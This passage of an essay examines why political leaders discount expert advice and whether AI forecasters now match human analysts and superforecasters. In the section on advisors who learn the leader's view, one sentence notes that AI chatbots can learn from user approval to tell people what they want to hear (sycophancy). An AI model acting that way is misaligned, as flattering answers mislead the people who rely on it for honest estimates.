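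The averages also hide people who get no benefit because they ignore the advice. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues), the newest meta-analysis, pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Few adopted the advice completely, even on trivial questions.

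People can discount advice without being vain, because they know the reasons for their own opinion but usually not the advisor's, as Yaniv et al. (2012) point out. They also cite earlier work by Yaniv and Milyavsky, in which participants gave other people's opinions about the same combined weight whether there were two, four or eight opinions. In related experiments, people dropped outliers, which makes sense, but they judged what was an outlier by its distance from their own opinion. A president who did this would ignore her analysts most when they disagreed with her most, which would look like motivated reasoning even if she had no preference about the answer.

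Jaquiery, in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that discounting advice looks foolish only because psychologists define the problem narrowly. Participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but outside it trusting the wrong person can do great harm, and they bring that caution into the experiment. This is a fair defence of the habit, but it is weaker for a head of government who has worked with the same analysts for years and could have checked their record.

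### What power adds

Leaders also have power, and several experiments suggest that power makes people discount advice more. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) began with a survey of 208 people about to start business school. They rated their own power at work, and their colleagues rated how much they took advice. After adjusting for, among other things, how good a leader the colleagues thought each person was, those with more power took slightly less advice, by 0.12 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of power. The raw correlation of −0.09 was too weak to distinguish from zero.

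The researchers then asked 254 adults to estimate the money in jars of coins. To vary how powerful the participants felt, the researchers had each of them write about a time when they had power over someone, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Participants then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The average weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 among those who wrote about meals. In a similar experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees, and the average was 0.19 in the high-power group and 0.25 in the low-power group. The high-power students' final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the low-power students, although chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one experiment in twelve.

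In both experiments, power made people more confident in their first answers without making those answers more accurate. This is overconfidence rather than motivated reasoning, because nobody has a reason to want a jar to contain $30 instead of $40.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found a different motive and a much larger effect. They gave 132 students a similar writing exercise and coin jars, and told half of them that their advisor had practised the task with feedback. The average weight of advice was 0.14 in the high-power group and 0.63 in the low-power group. When the advisor was experienced, high-power students ignored the advice in 76 percent of their judgments and low-power students in 9 percent. In another experiment with 199 students, high-power participants treated an advisor from the top 5 percent much like an average one, and reported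 feeling more competitive when the advisor was an expert. When the researchers made powerful participants feel cooperative towards their advisors, those participants gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice.

If that is right, some leaders resist experts because they want to be the person who knows best, whatever the answer is. But the gap of 0.49 is more than five times the gap that See and colleagues found with almost the same exercise and task. Harvard also revoked the tenure of one co-author, Francesca Gino, in 2025 after concluding that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, which she denies (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star*, 2025). This paper is not among the four at the centre of that investigation, but See and colleagues' smaller estimate is safer to use until another team repeats the experiment.

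### Before the estimate arrives

Unlike laboratory participants, leaders choose their advisors. In experiments by Jaquiery (2021), people who never learned the right answers put more trust in advisors who agreed with them, taking agreement as a sign of good advice. This is reasonable for someone who is usually right. Suppose a president answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and one of her advisors gets 80 percent right and another 60 percent. The better advisor will agree with her 62 percent of the time and the worse one 54 percent. But if she is right only 40 percent of the time, the worse advisor will agree with her more often, 48 percent of the time compared with 44. Overconfidence is then enough to lead her to the wrong advisor, even if she wants the best one. Motivated reasoning adds a preference that changes with the subject, so she might trust the treasury's economists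 on inflation but look for someone else on taxes.

A leader's choice of questions can be more revealing, because it can help distinguish motivated reasoning from overconfidence. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the US agencies' assessments of Iraq, wrote in 2006 that no policymaker in the administration asked him for one until a year into the war. Overconfidence could explain that. But Pillar also described officials repeatedly asking for material on links between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, which took up much of the analysts' time. Officials who thought they already knew everything about Iraq would have had no need to ask about those links. They requested material that could strengthen the case for war but not the assessments that could weaken it.

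Asking the same question repeatedly can bias the result even if every answer is honest. If no link exists, but each search has a 10 percent chance of producing a report that wrongly suggests one, ten independent searches have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one such report.

The evidence is most favorable to politicians at the attention stage. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini worked with Brazil's confederation of municipalities and published their results in 2021. In one experiment, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the findings of policy evaluations. The officials valued studies with larger samples more and changed their beliefs when they learned the results.

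Officials may neglect research for practical reasons rather than to avoid its conclusions. *What policymakers want* (2026), a brief from the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, found that policymakers cared most about political context, cost and whether a result had been repeated, and that studies rarely report these.

### How politicians read unwelcome numbers

The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics* summarises experiments in which Martin Baekgaard and colleagues separated motivated reasoning from difficulty with numbers among 954 Danish councillors. They first asked the councillors whether they preferred public or private provision of services. Later in the survey, the councillors saw an invented table of how many parents were satisfied or dissatisfied with two schools, and had to choose the school that performed better. The raw counts alone were misleading, but working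 out the proportions showed that 84 percent of parents were satisfied at one school and 75 percent at the other.

Some councillors saw a table that labelled the schools A and B. Between 73 and 77 percent of councillors in these groups answered correctly, regardless of their politics. Others saw the same numbers labelled as a public school and a private school. When the correct answer suited their politics, between 84 and 98 percent gave it. Among those whose politics it contradicted most, between 38 and 61 percent did. The low end of that range is worse than guessing, which would have been right half the time. A version about road maintenance showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

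A likely explanation for this is that people stop at a first impression when they like it and check it when they don't. On a problem with a tempting wrong answer, that habit produces mistakes that favour the conclusion they prefer. Plain overconfidence can't explain the pattern, because an overconfident councillor would rush the arithmetic in every version and do no worse when the private school came out ahead.

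The councillors may instead have been weighing the new evidence against past experience, which is often rational. A councillor who has seen many good public schools may doubt a single table that favours a private one. But the researchers had told the councillors to judge only by the table, and a third experiment also counts against this explanation. In that experiment, councillors saw one, three or five comparisons of two rehabilitation providers, all pointing the same way. If they had been weighing the evidence against experience, more comparisons should have brought the two political camps closer together, but they did not.

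As the number of comparisons rose from one to five, the gap in correct answers between councillors who welcomed the result and those who didn't grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the result, whose rate of correct answers rose from 77 to 92 percent, while the rate for those who disliked it hardly changed. The extra evidence did not clearly backfire, but it failed to help the councillors who needed it. The growth in the gap was statistically clear only when the private provider was better.

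Aarhus BSS's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that the results were largely the same for ordinary voters. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, add that politicians probably give way eventually, because few can stay credible while denying unambiguous evidence for years. The experiment lasted only minutes, so it couldn't test this.

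Christensen and Moynihan used a table about elderly care to test whether Danish councillors reason better when they have to explain themselves. Of the 2,445 councillors invited, 889 took part, along with 2,109 members of the public. Without having to justify their answers, the councillors had an expected rate of correct answers that fell from 92 percent when the result was most welcome to 57 percent when it was least welcome. For the public, it fell from 83 to 32 percent.

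The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their answers. This made members of the public rely less on their political attitudes, but it made politicians rely on them more. In a separate experiment, 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public chose which pieces of information to open, and both groups worked harder when they had to justify themselves, so lack of effort does not explain the politicians' response. They seem to have used the extra effort to defend their existing views. Politicians practise this for a living, and voters punish them for changing their minds. This fits Joshua Rovner's finding that leaders tolerate unwelcome estimates less once they have committed themselves in public. Requiring leaders to explain why they rejected an estimate might therefore lead them to produce better excuses without making them defer more.

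Other officials have done better. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments with policymakers, aid workers and researchers at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The participants predicted how well a programme would work, saw the results of studies, and then predicted again. Their predictions moved towards the evidence, but results that were better than they expected moved them further than results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were.

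Only the preference for good news looks like motivated reasoning. Ignoring precision is an ordinary mistake that can favour either side. The People Lab found a similar mistake among policymakers, who were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects but gave little weight to the quality of a study's design. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which a large result makes the study behind it look more trustworthy. Even a leader with no preferred conclusion could therefore choose a dramatic estimate over a careful one.

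### When officials act on what they learn

A leader can accept an estimate and still avoid using it. Christensen and Moynihan describe politicians who play down the importance of information that doesn't support the conclusion they want. In an earlier Danish experiment, left-leaning politicians generally rated academic results as less important than pupils' well-being, but they reversed that ranking when they saw that public schools had the better academic results. They had read the data correctly and changed what counted as success. Overconfidence would not produce this reversal, because these politicians were not defending an estimate of their own.

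The best evidence of officials using advice comes from the second experiment by Hjort and colleagues. They told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes on time. One to two years later, the researchers checked which municipalities were sending such letters. Learning about the research had raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, or about a third. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a survey answer because it measures a real decision by elected executives.

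The result is consistent with the Danish experiments. Reminder letters are cheap, they bring in money, and no party had campaigned against them, so most of the mayors had little reason to favour a particular conclusion. The Danish researchers deliberately chose one of the most contested issues in local politics. Together, the results suggest that politicians learn readily where they are uncommitted, and that much evidence goes unused because nobody has shown it to them. They also suggest that success in advising politicians on such questions is a poor guide to how they would treat advice against a policy they had campaigned on. When the advice comes from algorithms, this pattern is called selective adherence.

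Even on the easy question, most of the mayors who learned about the letters and were not already planning to send them still did not send them. A mayor might lack staff or doubt that a result from elsewhere would hold in her town, so not sending the letters is not evidence of bias.

### Advisors who learn what the leader thinks

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), by the economist Canice Prendergast, shows why an advisor may stop saying what they believe, even if the leader sincerely wants the truth and the advisor doesn't care what she decides. In the model, a manager wants subordinates to work hard at finding things out, but can't observe their effort or wait for events to reveal who was right. The manager's own opinion is the only available check on what they report.

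In the garrison example, suppose the president rewards analysts whose estimates come close to hers. This is sensible at first, because closeness to her estimate is a rough sign of effort. An analyst who has done the work typically misses the truth by 10 days, one who has guessed misses by 30, and the president herself misses by 20. The hard-working analyst will therefore usually land about 22 days from her estimate, and the one who guessed about 36.

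Now suppose the analysts hear what she thinks, with a typical error of 10 days. They found that the city can hold for 40 days, and they hear that she thinks 70. If they want to get as close as possible to her figure, they should use both their own finding and the rumour as clues to it, but give the rumour five-sixths of the weight, so they report 65. If she takes this report at face value and gives it the 0.8 weight that their actual finding would have deserved, she settles on 66 days instead of 46. She will also feel surer of herself, because her experts seem to have confirmed her view.

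Knowing about the problem barely helps her. She could try to remove her own opinion from the analysts' report, but she doesn't know exactly what they heard, and the correction multiplies any error in the rumour by five. The corrected figure typically misses by 51 days. If she combines it with her own estimate as well as possible, she will miss by about 19 days, compared with 20 if she had no analysts and 9 if they were honest.

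The rumour also removes most of the incentive to work. An analyst who has heard it lands about 9.1 days from the leader's figure if she works hard and about 9.6 if she doesn't, so effort earns her little extra reward. Prendergast concluded that an organisation may do better to weaken rewards for matching the leader's view, accepting less effort in exchange for honesty. Job security for analysts has a similar effect. A leader can also hide her opinion, as President Kennedy tried to do during the Cuban missile crisis by staying away from some of his advisors' meetings so that they would speak more freely. AI chatbots can also learn from users' approval to tell them what they want to hear, a problem called sycophancy.

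Everyone in this model reasons soundly. A leader who instead reasons towards a conclusion she prefers gets worse advice, because she also rewards agreement for its own sake. The model also implies that leaders who make their opinions well known learn the least from their analysts. If the analysts know a leader's exact estimate, they please her most by reporting it back to her, and she learns nothing.

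### The dismissals of 2025

In 2025, Donald Trump's administration dismissed senior intelligence officials after assessments that contradicted his public views on Venezuela and Iran. In April, the National Intelligence Council had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's U.S. operations. The administration had used that alleged link to justify deporting Venezuelans under a 1798 wartime law. In May, soon after the government released the assessment, Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working with the president to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias.

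In August, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In June, the agency had produced a preliminary assessment that American strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months. The agency had low confidence in the assessment, and the White House called it wrong. The CIA director said newer intelligence showed damage that would take years to repair. The Pentagon attributed the dismissal to a loss of confidence in Kruse but gave no details.

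The timing makes it plausible that these officials lost their jobs because of the assessments, but doesn't prove it. An official can be biased and also write something a president dislikes. Hegseth removed two other senior officers on the same day as Kruse, which suggests that the Iran assessment was not his only concern. The administration published little evidence for its explanations, so outsiders can't confirm or reject them.

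The effect on other analysts doesn't depend on the true reason for the dismissals. Anyone who thinks there is a fair chance that the assessments caused them has learned that disagreeing is risky. In Prendergast's terms, analysts already knew the president's opinion, and the reward for matching it had gone up.

Yet in 2026 the same council and the CIA's director still produced unwelcome assessments about war and negotiations with Iran. Professional standards, loyalty to colleagues and the fear of being wrong in public evidently still had some influence. However, the unwelcome estimates that became known are not a fair sample, because when an analyst softens an estimate or decides not to write it, journalists have nothing to find.

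### From students and councillors to heads of government

In *Power, Confidence, and Decision-Making*, a summary for New York University, See and Morrison extend their findings to "CEOs or presidents of countries", but no CEOs or presidents took part in the experiments. Participants guessed the contents of jars or the price of tuition, and spent a few minutes recalling a moment of power before they saw the advice. A president has real power for years, which could make the effect much larger. But she has also had years to learn that her guesses are often wrong, and she has a staff whose job is to tell her so, which could make it smaller. The experiments make it likely that power increases confidence, but they provide almost no evidence of how much less a head of government listens to advice.

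How leaders reached high office may affect how they treat advice more than power itself does. Many won after experts told them they would lose, and may have learned from this to discount expert advice. Politicians who ignored such advice and lost are not in office, so even if ignoring it usually fails, the people at the top will include many for whom it worked.

The Danish results carry over better. The participants were elected politicians judging services they were responsible for, and ordinary voters showed the bias too, so it doesn't seem to depend on the office. Heads of government have more at stake in being right, which should reduce the bias. But the councillors who had to justify themselves worked harder and became more biased, and presidents have to justify themselves constantly. The historical cases are consistent with this, since Stalin and Zelensky both found reasons to doubt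 warnings that did not fit their view of the enemy. Still, a councillor loses nothing by misreading an invented table, so the size of the gap in these experiments may be a poor guide to decisions about war.

Brazilian mayors are the closest to heads of government in one respect, because they run an administration and can order it to act. Their experience probably carries over to questions on which a president has no strong view or public position. Such questions make up much of a government's work, though historians seldom write about them.

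Almost all the experiments also leave out part of the filter. The researcher chooses the advisor and the question, and puts the answer in front of the participant. In a presidency, the president's preferences and her staff's guesses about them affect who advises her, what they are asked, and whether their answer reaches her. Suppose welcome advice has a 95 percent chance of passing each of the five stages and unwelcome advice has an 80 percent chance. An experiment on any single stage would show a difference of only 15 percentage points. If the stages are independent, 77 percent of the welcome advice would affect the decision, but only 33 percent of the unwelcome advice would.

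## Can AI systems be shown to give better estimates than human analysts?

The better the advice, the more a leader loses by filtering it, so the case for deferring to an AI depends on how accurate it is and whether anyone can demonstrate that accuracy on the kind of question she faces. The natural comparison is with her own analysts, but few governments know how accurate theirs are. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their analysts' accuracy.

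### How accurate are human analysts?

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

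From 2005 to 2011, Canadian intelligence analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts after having outside experts establish what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, and the analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Forecasting the overall rate of such events every time would have given a worse score of 0.24. The analysts' main fault was excessive caution, especially on hard questions and those that mattered most for policy. Changing every 75 percent forecast to 90 percent and every 90 percent forecast to 100 percent would have made their forecasts more accurate.

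The finished reports left out the numbers. Mandel and Irwin found that accuracy falls substantially when readers supply their own meanings for words such as "likely", so the leaders who read these reports may have been left with much less accurate estimates than the analysts had made.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the Canadian analysts' questions were hard enough to show much skill. Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts forecast little better than chance, but many of those forecasts looked five years ahead or more, while 96 percent of the Canadian ones looked ahead less than a year. The Canadian analysts also scored 0 or 0.01 more than half the time, which suggests that many questions were easy. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and found no evidence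 that easy questions explained the analysts' accuracy. The analysts did as well on their reports' key judgments as on the rest, though an important judgment can also be an easy one.

The other large body of evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies launched in 2011. As *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes, five university groups competed to forecast world events most accurately. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won. In the first two years, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts for the project about 199 events. Some were consistently more accurate than others, and the project called the best superforecasters. The project's best teams achieved Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts.

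The evidence that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets, as admirers often say they did, is weaker than it sounds. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, reports in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that the project's best methods were 34.7 percent more accurate than a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, over 139 questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The company has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the weakness of markets rather than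 of analysts.

Leaders mostly read written reports, whose accuracy is harder to score than a prediction market's. In one attempt to score them, researchers asked people to read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities the text implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that the readers' estimates were strongly correlated with their own opinions about the events, so the estimates may not have measured the reports at all.

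### AI's record so far

The strongest AI forecasters are language models inside a larger program. The system built by the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which such programs, or bots, answer some of the same questions as ten professional forecasters, without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, does the same for the professionals, and compares the two teams. A negative score means the professionals did better. The table's first five rows are from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the last is from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

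| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

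The scores use logarithms of probabilities, so on yes-or-no questions a score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots gave it, and −1.25 means about 1.01 times. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in more than nine tournaments out of ten. But it doesn't prove the teams were equal, since the interval includes a modest lead for either side.

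Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, but only four did in summer. Which bots are on a team also matters, because a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from datasets, such as stock prices and conflict statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy could no longer be distinguished from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment.

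The benchmark converts Brier scores into an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50 percent scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by the autumn, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The corresponding Brier scores are roughly 0.097 for the superforecasters and the best AI, and 0.138 for ordinary people.

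Results like these have changed some forecasters' minds. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close. He also thinks judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it to replace research they have no time to do, and an AI can do a week of that research in half an hour. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but he reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to both people and machines.

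### An old baseline and visible prices

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems are answering new questions today. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research from the original tournament shows that teams do better. Good Judgment adds that many of the questions suit machines, and that even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend mainly on data.

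Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its complaints are reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and in October Harford reported that it was still gathering human forecasts. The complaint about the old baseline doesn't apply to FutureEval, where people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led "by a large margin", but they did not lead by a large margin in the two tournaments published since. The complaint about question types applies more to FutureEval. Its spring examples include Tesla's car deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares, and all its questions resolve within months.

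Another problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price, so a system could score well by copying it. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, therefore tested whether 527 entrants had improved on the market. It found that 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because some of so many entrants will beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have shown a significant improvement on the market if tested alone.

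This objection weakens claims that AI has outstanding judgment more than claims that it matches people, since the superforecasters also failed the corrected test. A more worrying result for leaders is that ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 on market questions when they saw the market price and only 51.5 when they didn't, barely better than always saying 50 percent. Those models lacked the tools that specialised systems use, so the best systems would probably score higher than 51.5 without a price. But most of the questions that intelligence agencies answer have no public market. Much of the relevant evidence is also secret, and these tournaments don't compare AI with analysts who can read it.

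The Financial Times tested an AI system on decisions about US interest rates, where good market prices exist. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but did not beat it and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100 percent chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. The advantage was small, because once the cut came, a forecast of 92 percent would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100 percent.

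### Can any forecaster do much better?

In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI cannot remove surprise from intelligence. He points out that AI may lack the information it needs about closed countries such as North Korea, and that adversaries can plant false information. An AI that learns from the past may also miss something new, as American analysts did when they misjudged Soviet plans for Cuba in 1962. Politics is harder to predict than the weather because governments react to one another's forecasts and moves.

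These points are good evidence that an AI would be fallible, but they apply to human analysts too. Human analysts made the mistake about Cuba, and they also lack information about North Korea and learn from history. An AI could be surprised regularly and still be surprised less often than they are. Brenner's argument would favour people only if they handled unprecedented events better than AI, and forecasts of AI progress suggest that they may not. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and it solved one.

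In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people who work in teams with simple software. They think much of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that skilled people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. The results so far fit this prediction, because the bots have caught up with the professionals but not clearly passed them. The results would look the same if the bots were still improving and happened to be level with the professionals in 2026, so the next few tournaments will be more informative.

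Forecasts can probably be at least slightly more accurate than those of the best people. If a person and an AI are equally accurate but give different probabilities, the average of their forecasts will have a better Brier score than either. On each question, the gain is a quarter of the squared difference between them. If they typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging improves the score by 0.2² ÷ 4, or 0.01. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench is about four times as large as that gain.

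AI could be more useful than a team of people even if it were only as accurate. Alexander notes that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so for most questions a leader's realistic alternative to an AI forecast is an unrecorded guess by someone in the room.

### How many questions would prove it?

Suppose a government gives an AI and its analysts the same forecasting questions and scores each answer by its squared error, so lower is better. For one event, the AI estimates a 60 percent chance and the analysts estimate 40. If the event happens, the AI scores 0.16 and the analysts 0.36. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed. Either way, one side is ahead by 0.2. If the AI is better by 0.02 on average over many questions like this, it will have the better score on only 55 percent of them, and the analysts will often be ahead after a short run.

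Statisticians commonly want a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and only a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. These requirements contribute the 0.84 and the 1.96 in the formula:

questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 780

Here 0.2 is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question, and 0.02 is the average advantage the government hopes to detect. An advantage of 0.02 is worth having because it is about half the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 would take about 3,100 questions.

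A smaller test is enough when the two sides mostly agree. The figures in *The Copier Line* imply that the difference between the superforecasters and the market had a standard deviation of only about 0.065 per question, in which case about 80 questions could reveal an advantage of 0.02. But an AI that seldom disagrees with the analysts gives a leader little reason to switch. A larger test is needed when the questions are related. If an AI misjudges a war, that one mistake may make it wrong on twenty questions about the war, so those questions provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones.

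The Canadian division produced about 250 scored forecasts a year, so it would have needed around three years to run the larger test. FutureEval has about 100 shared questions a season, so it would need eight seasons. AI companies would have replaced their models several times by then, so the government's results would describe a system that was no longer in use.

A president who made ten decisions a year about the use of force would need 78 years to test an AI's estimates on those decisions alone. She could instead rely on the AI's record on smaller, more frequent questions, such as car sales or elections, but she would have to assume that skill at predicting them carries over to wars. Without a record, she would be choosing between advisors on reputation, though even a convincing record might not persuade her to follow the AI.

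An average Brier score also doesn't capture the errors a leader most wants to avoid. Tetlock and Mellers observe that it penalizes overestimating and underestimating a danger equally. A forecaster whose only mistake was about a world war would still have an excellent score.

### What happens if we act?

Forecasting tournaments mostly use questions that treat the future as fixed, because these are the easiest to score. Willmoore Kendall criticized analysts for treating the future this way. A leader deciding whether to bomb a country or arm an ally needs to know what will happen if she does it and what will happen if she doesn't, but only the forecast for the option she chooses can be checked against what happens.

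Outsiders can check the National Intelligence Council's 2026 estimate about regime change in Iran only because the United States attacked. If the estimate had persuaded President Trump to stay out, nobody could have scored it. So an advisor who talks leaders out of bad policies leaves no record of having been right about them. Mandel and Barnes left out the Canadian analysts' "if X happens, then Y" forecasts, which made up 15 percent of all the judgments in the reports.

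Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a leader about cause and effect. If governments send weapons mainly to cities that are already in serious trouble, cities that receive weapons might fall more often than cities that don't, even if the weapons help. An AI could then accurately forecast that a city is more likely to fall if the president arms it, but she would be wrong to conclude that she should withhold the weapons.

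The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025 and found them noticeably worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander writes that the researchers expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average intelligent person. AI compares much better with human forecasters on ordinary questions.

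The institute's researchers are trying to measure causal forecasting with *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. They can save a game and play on from that point many times, with and without a particular decision, to see what difference it makes. Alexander hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions will be similar in the game and the real world. It may be, but the game has fixed rules, and an AI could master them without learning anything about how a government in Tehran would respond to an attack.

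For now, a leader has to judge an AI's answer to such a question largely by the reasons given for it, as she would judge an analyst's. De Neufville thinks a probability alone is of little use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less likely. AI can easily answer dozens of these follow-up questions. Harford worries that when a machine supplies the forecast, experts and decision-makers don't think through the possibilities together, as a good planning exercise makes them do. A president who has worked through what could go wrong may notice sooner when it does, even if her own estimate was no better than the machine's.

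## Do officials and experts follow machine advice when it is better?

A leader still has to decide whether to rely on an AI, even if a test shows that it estimates better than her analysts. Judges, doctors and civil servants have faced a similar decision for decades. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human experts, and the formulas did better. When William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in 2000, the formulas were 10 percent more accurate on average. Many professionals continued to use their own judgment.

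### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first experiment, 361 people saw the application data of real business students and predicted each student's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for predicting ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

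Participants who had watched the model make predictions were much less likely to choose it. In five experiments with 2,367 people, 83 percent of those who saw both the model's predictions and human ones saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to bet on the model. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, but seeing their own larger mistakes hardly changed their confidence in themselves.

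Their disappointment with the model is understandable. Its predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and guessing 50 for every student would have been off by about 25 if the students were spread evenly across the class. But the participants' own predictions were off by about 27, so they gave up a slightly useful model for predictions that were worse than guessing 50 every time.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference among people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45 percent of the way toward it, compared with 30 percent for those who thought it came from other people. In another experiment,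 participants chose whose estimate would determine their pay. The algorithm was chosen by 88 percent of those choosing between it and another participant, and by 66 percent of those choosing between it and themselves.

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online volunteers with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Both groups made four estimates, including the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017, and received identical advice. The volunteers gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight either way, and their forecasts were less accurate than the volunteers' when both groups thought the advice came from an algorithm.

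The accuracy comparison rests on only three forecasts, which is a small basis for a conclusion about officials. On one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12 percent chance that governments would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, which they did. The experiment is stronger evidence that the professionals neglected advice than that neglecting it usually makes their forecasts less accurate.

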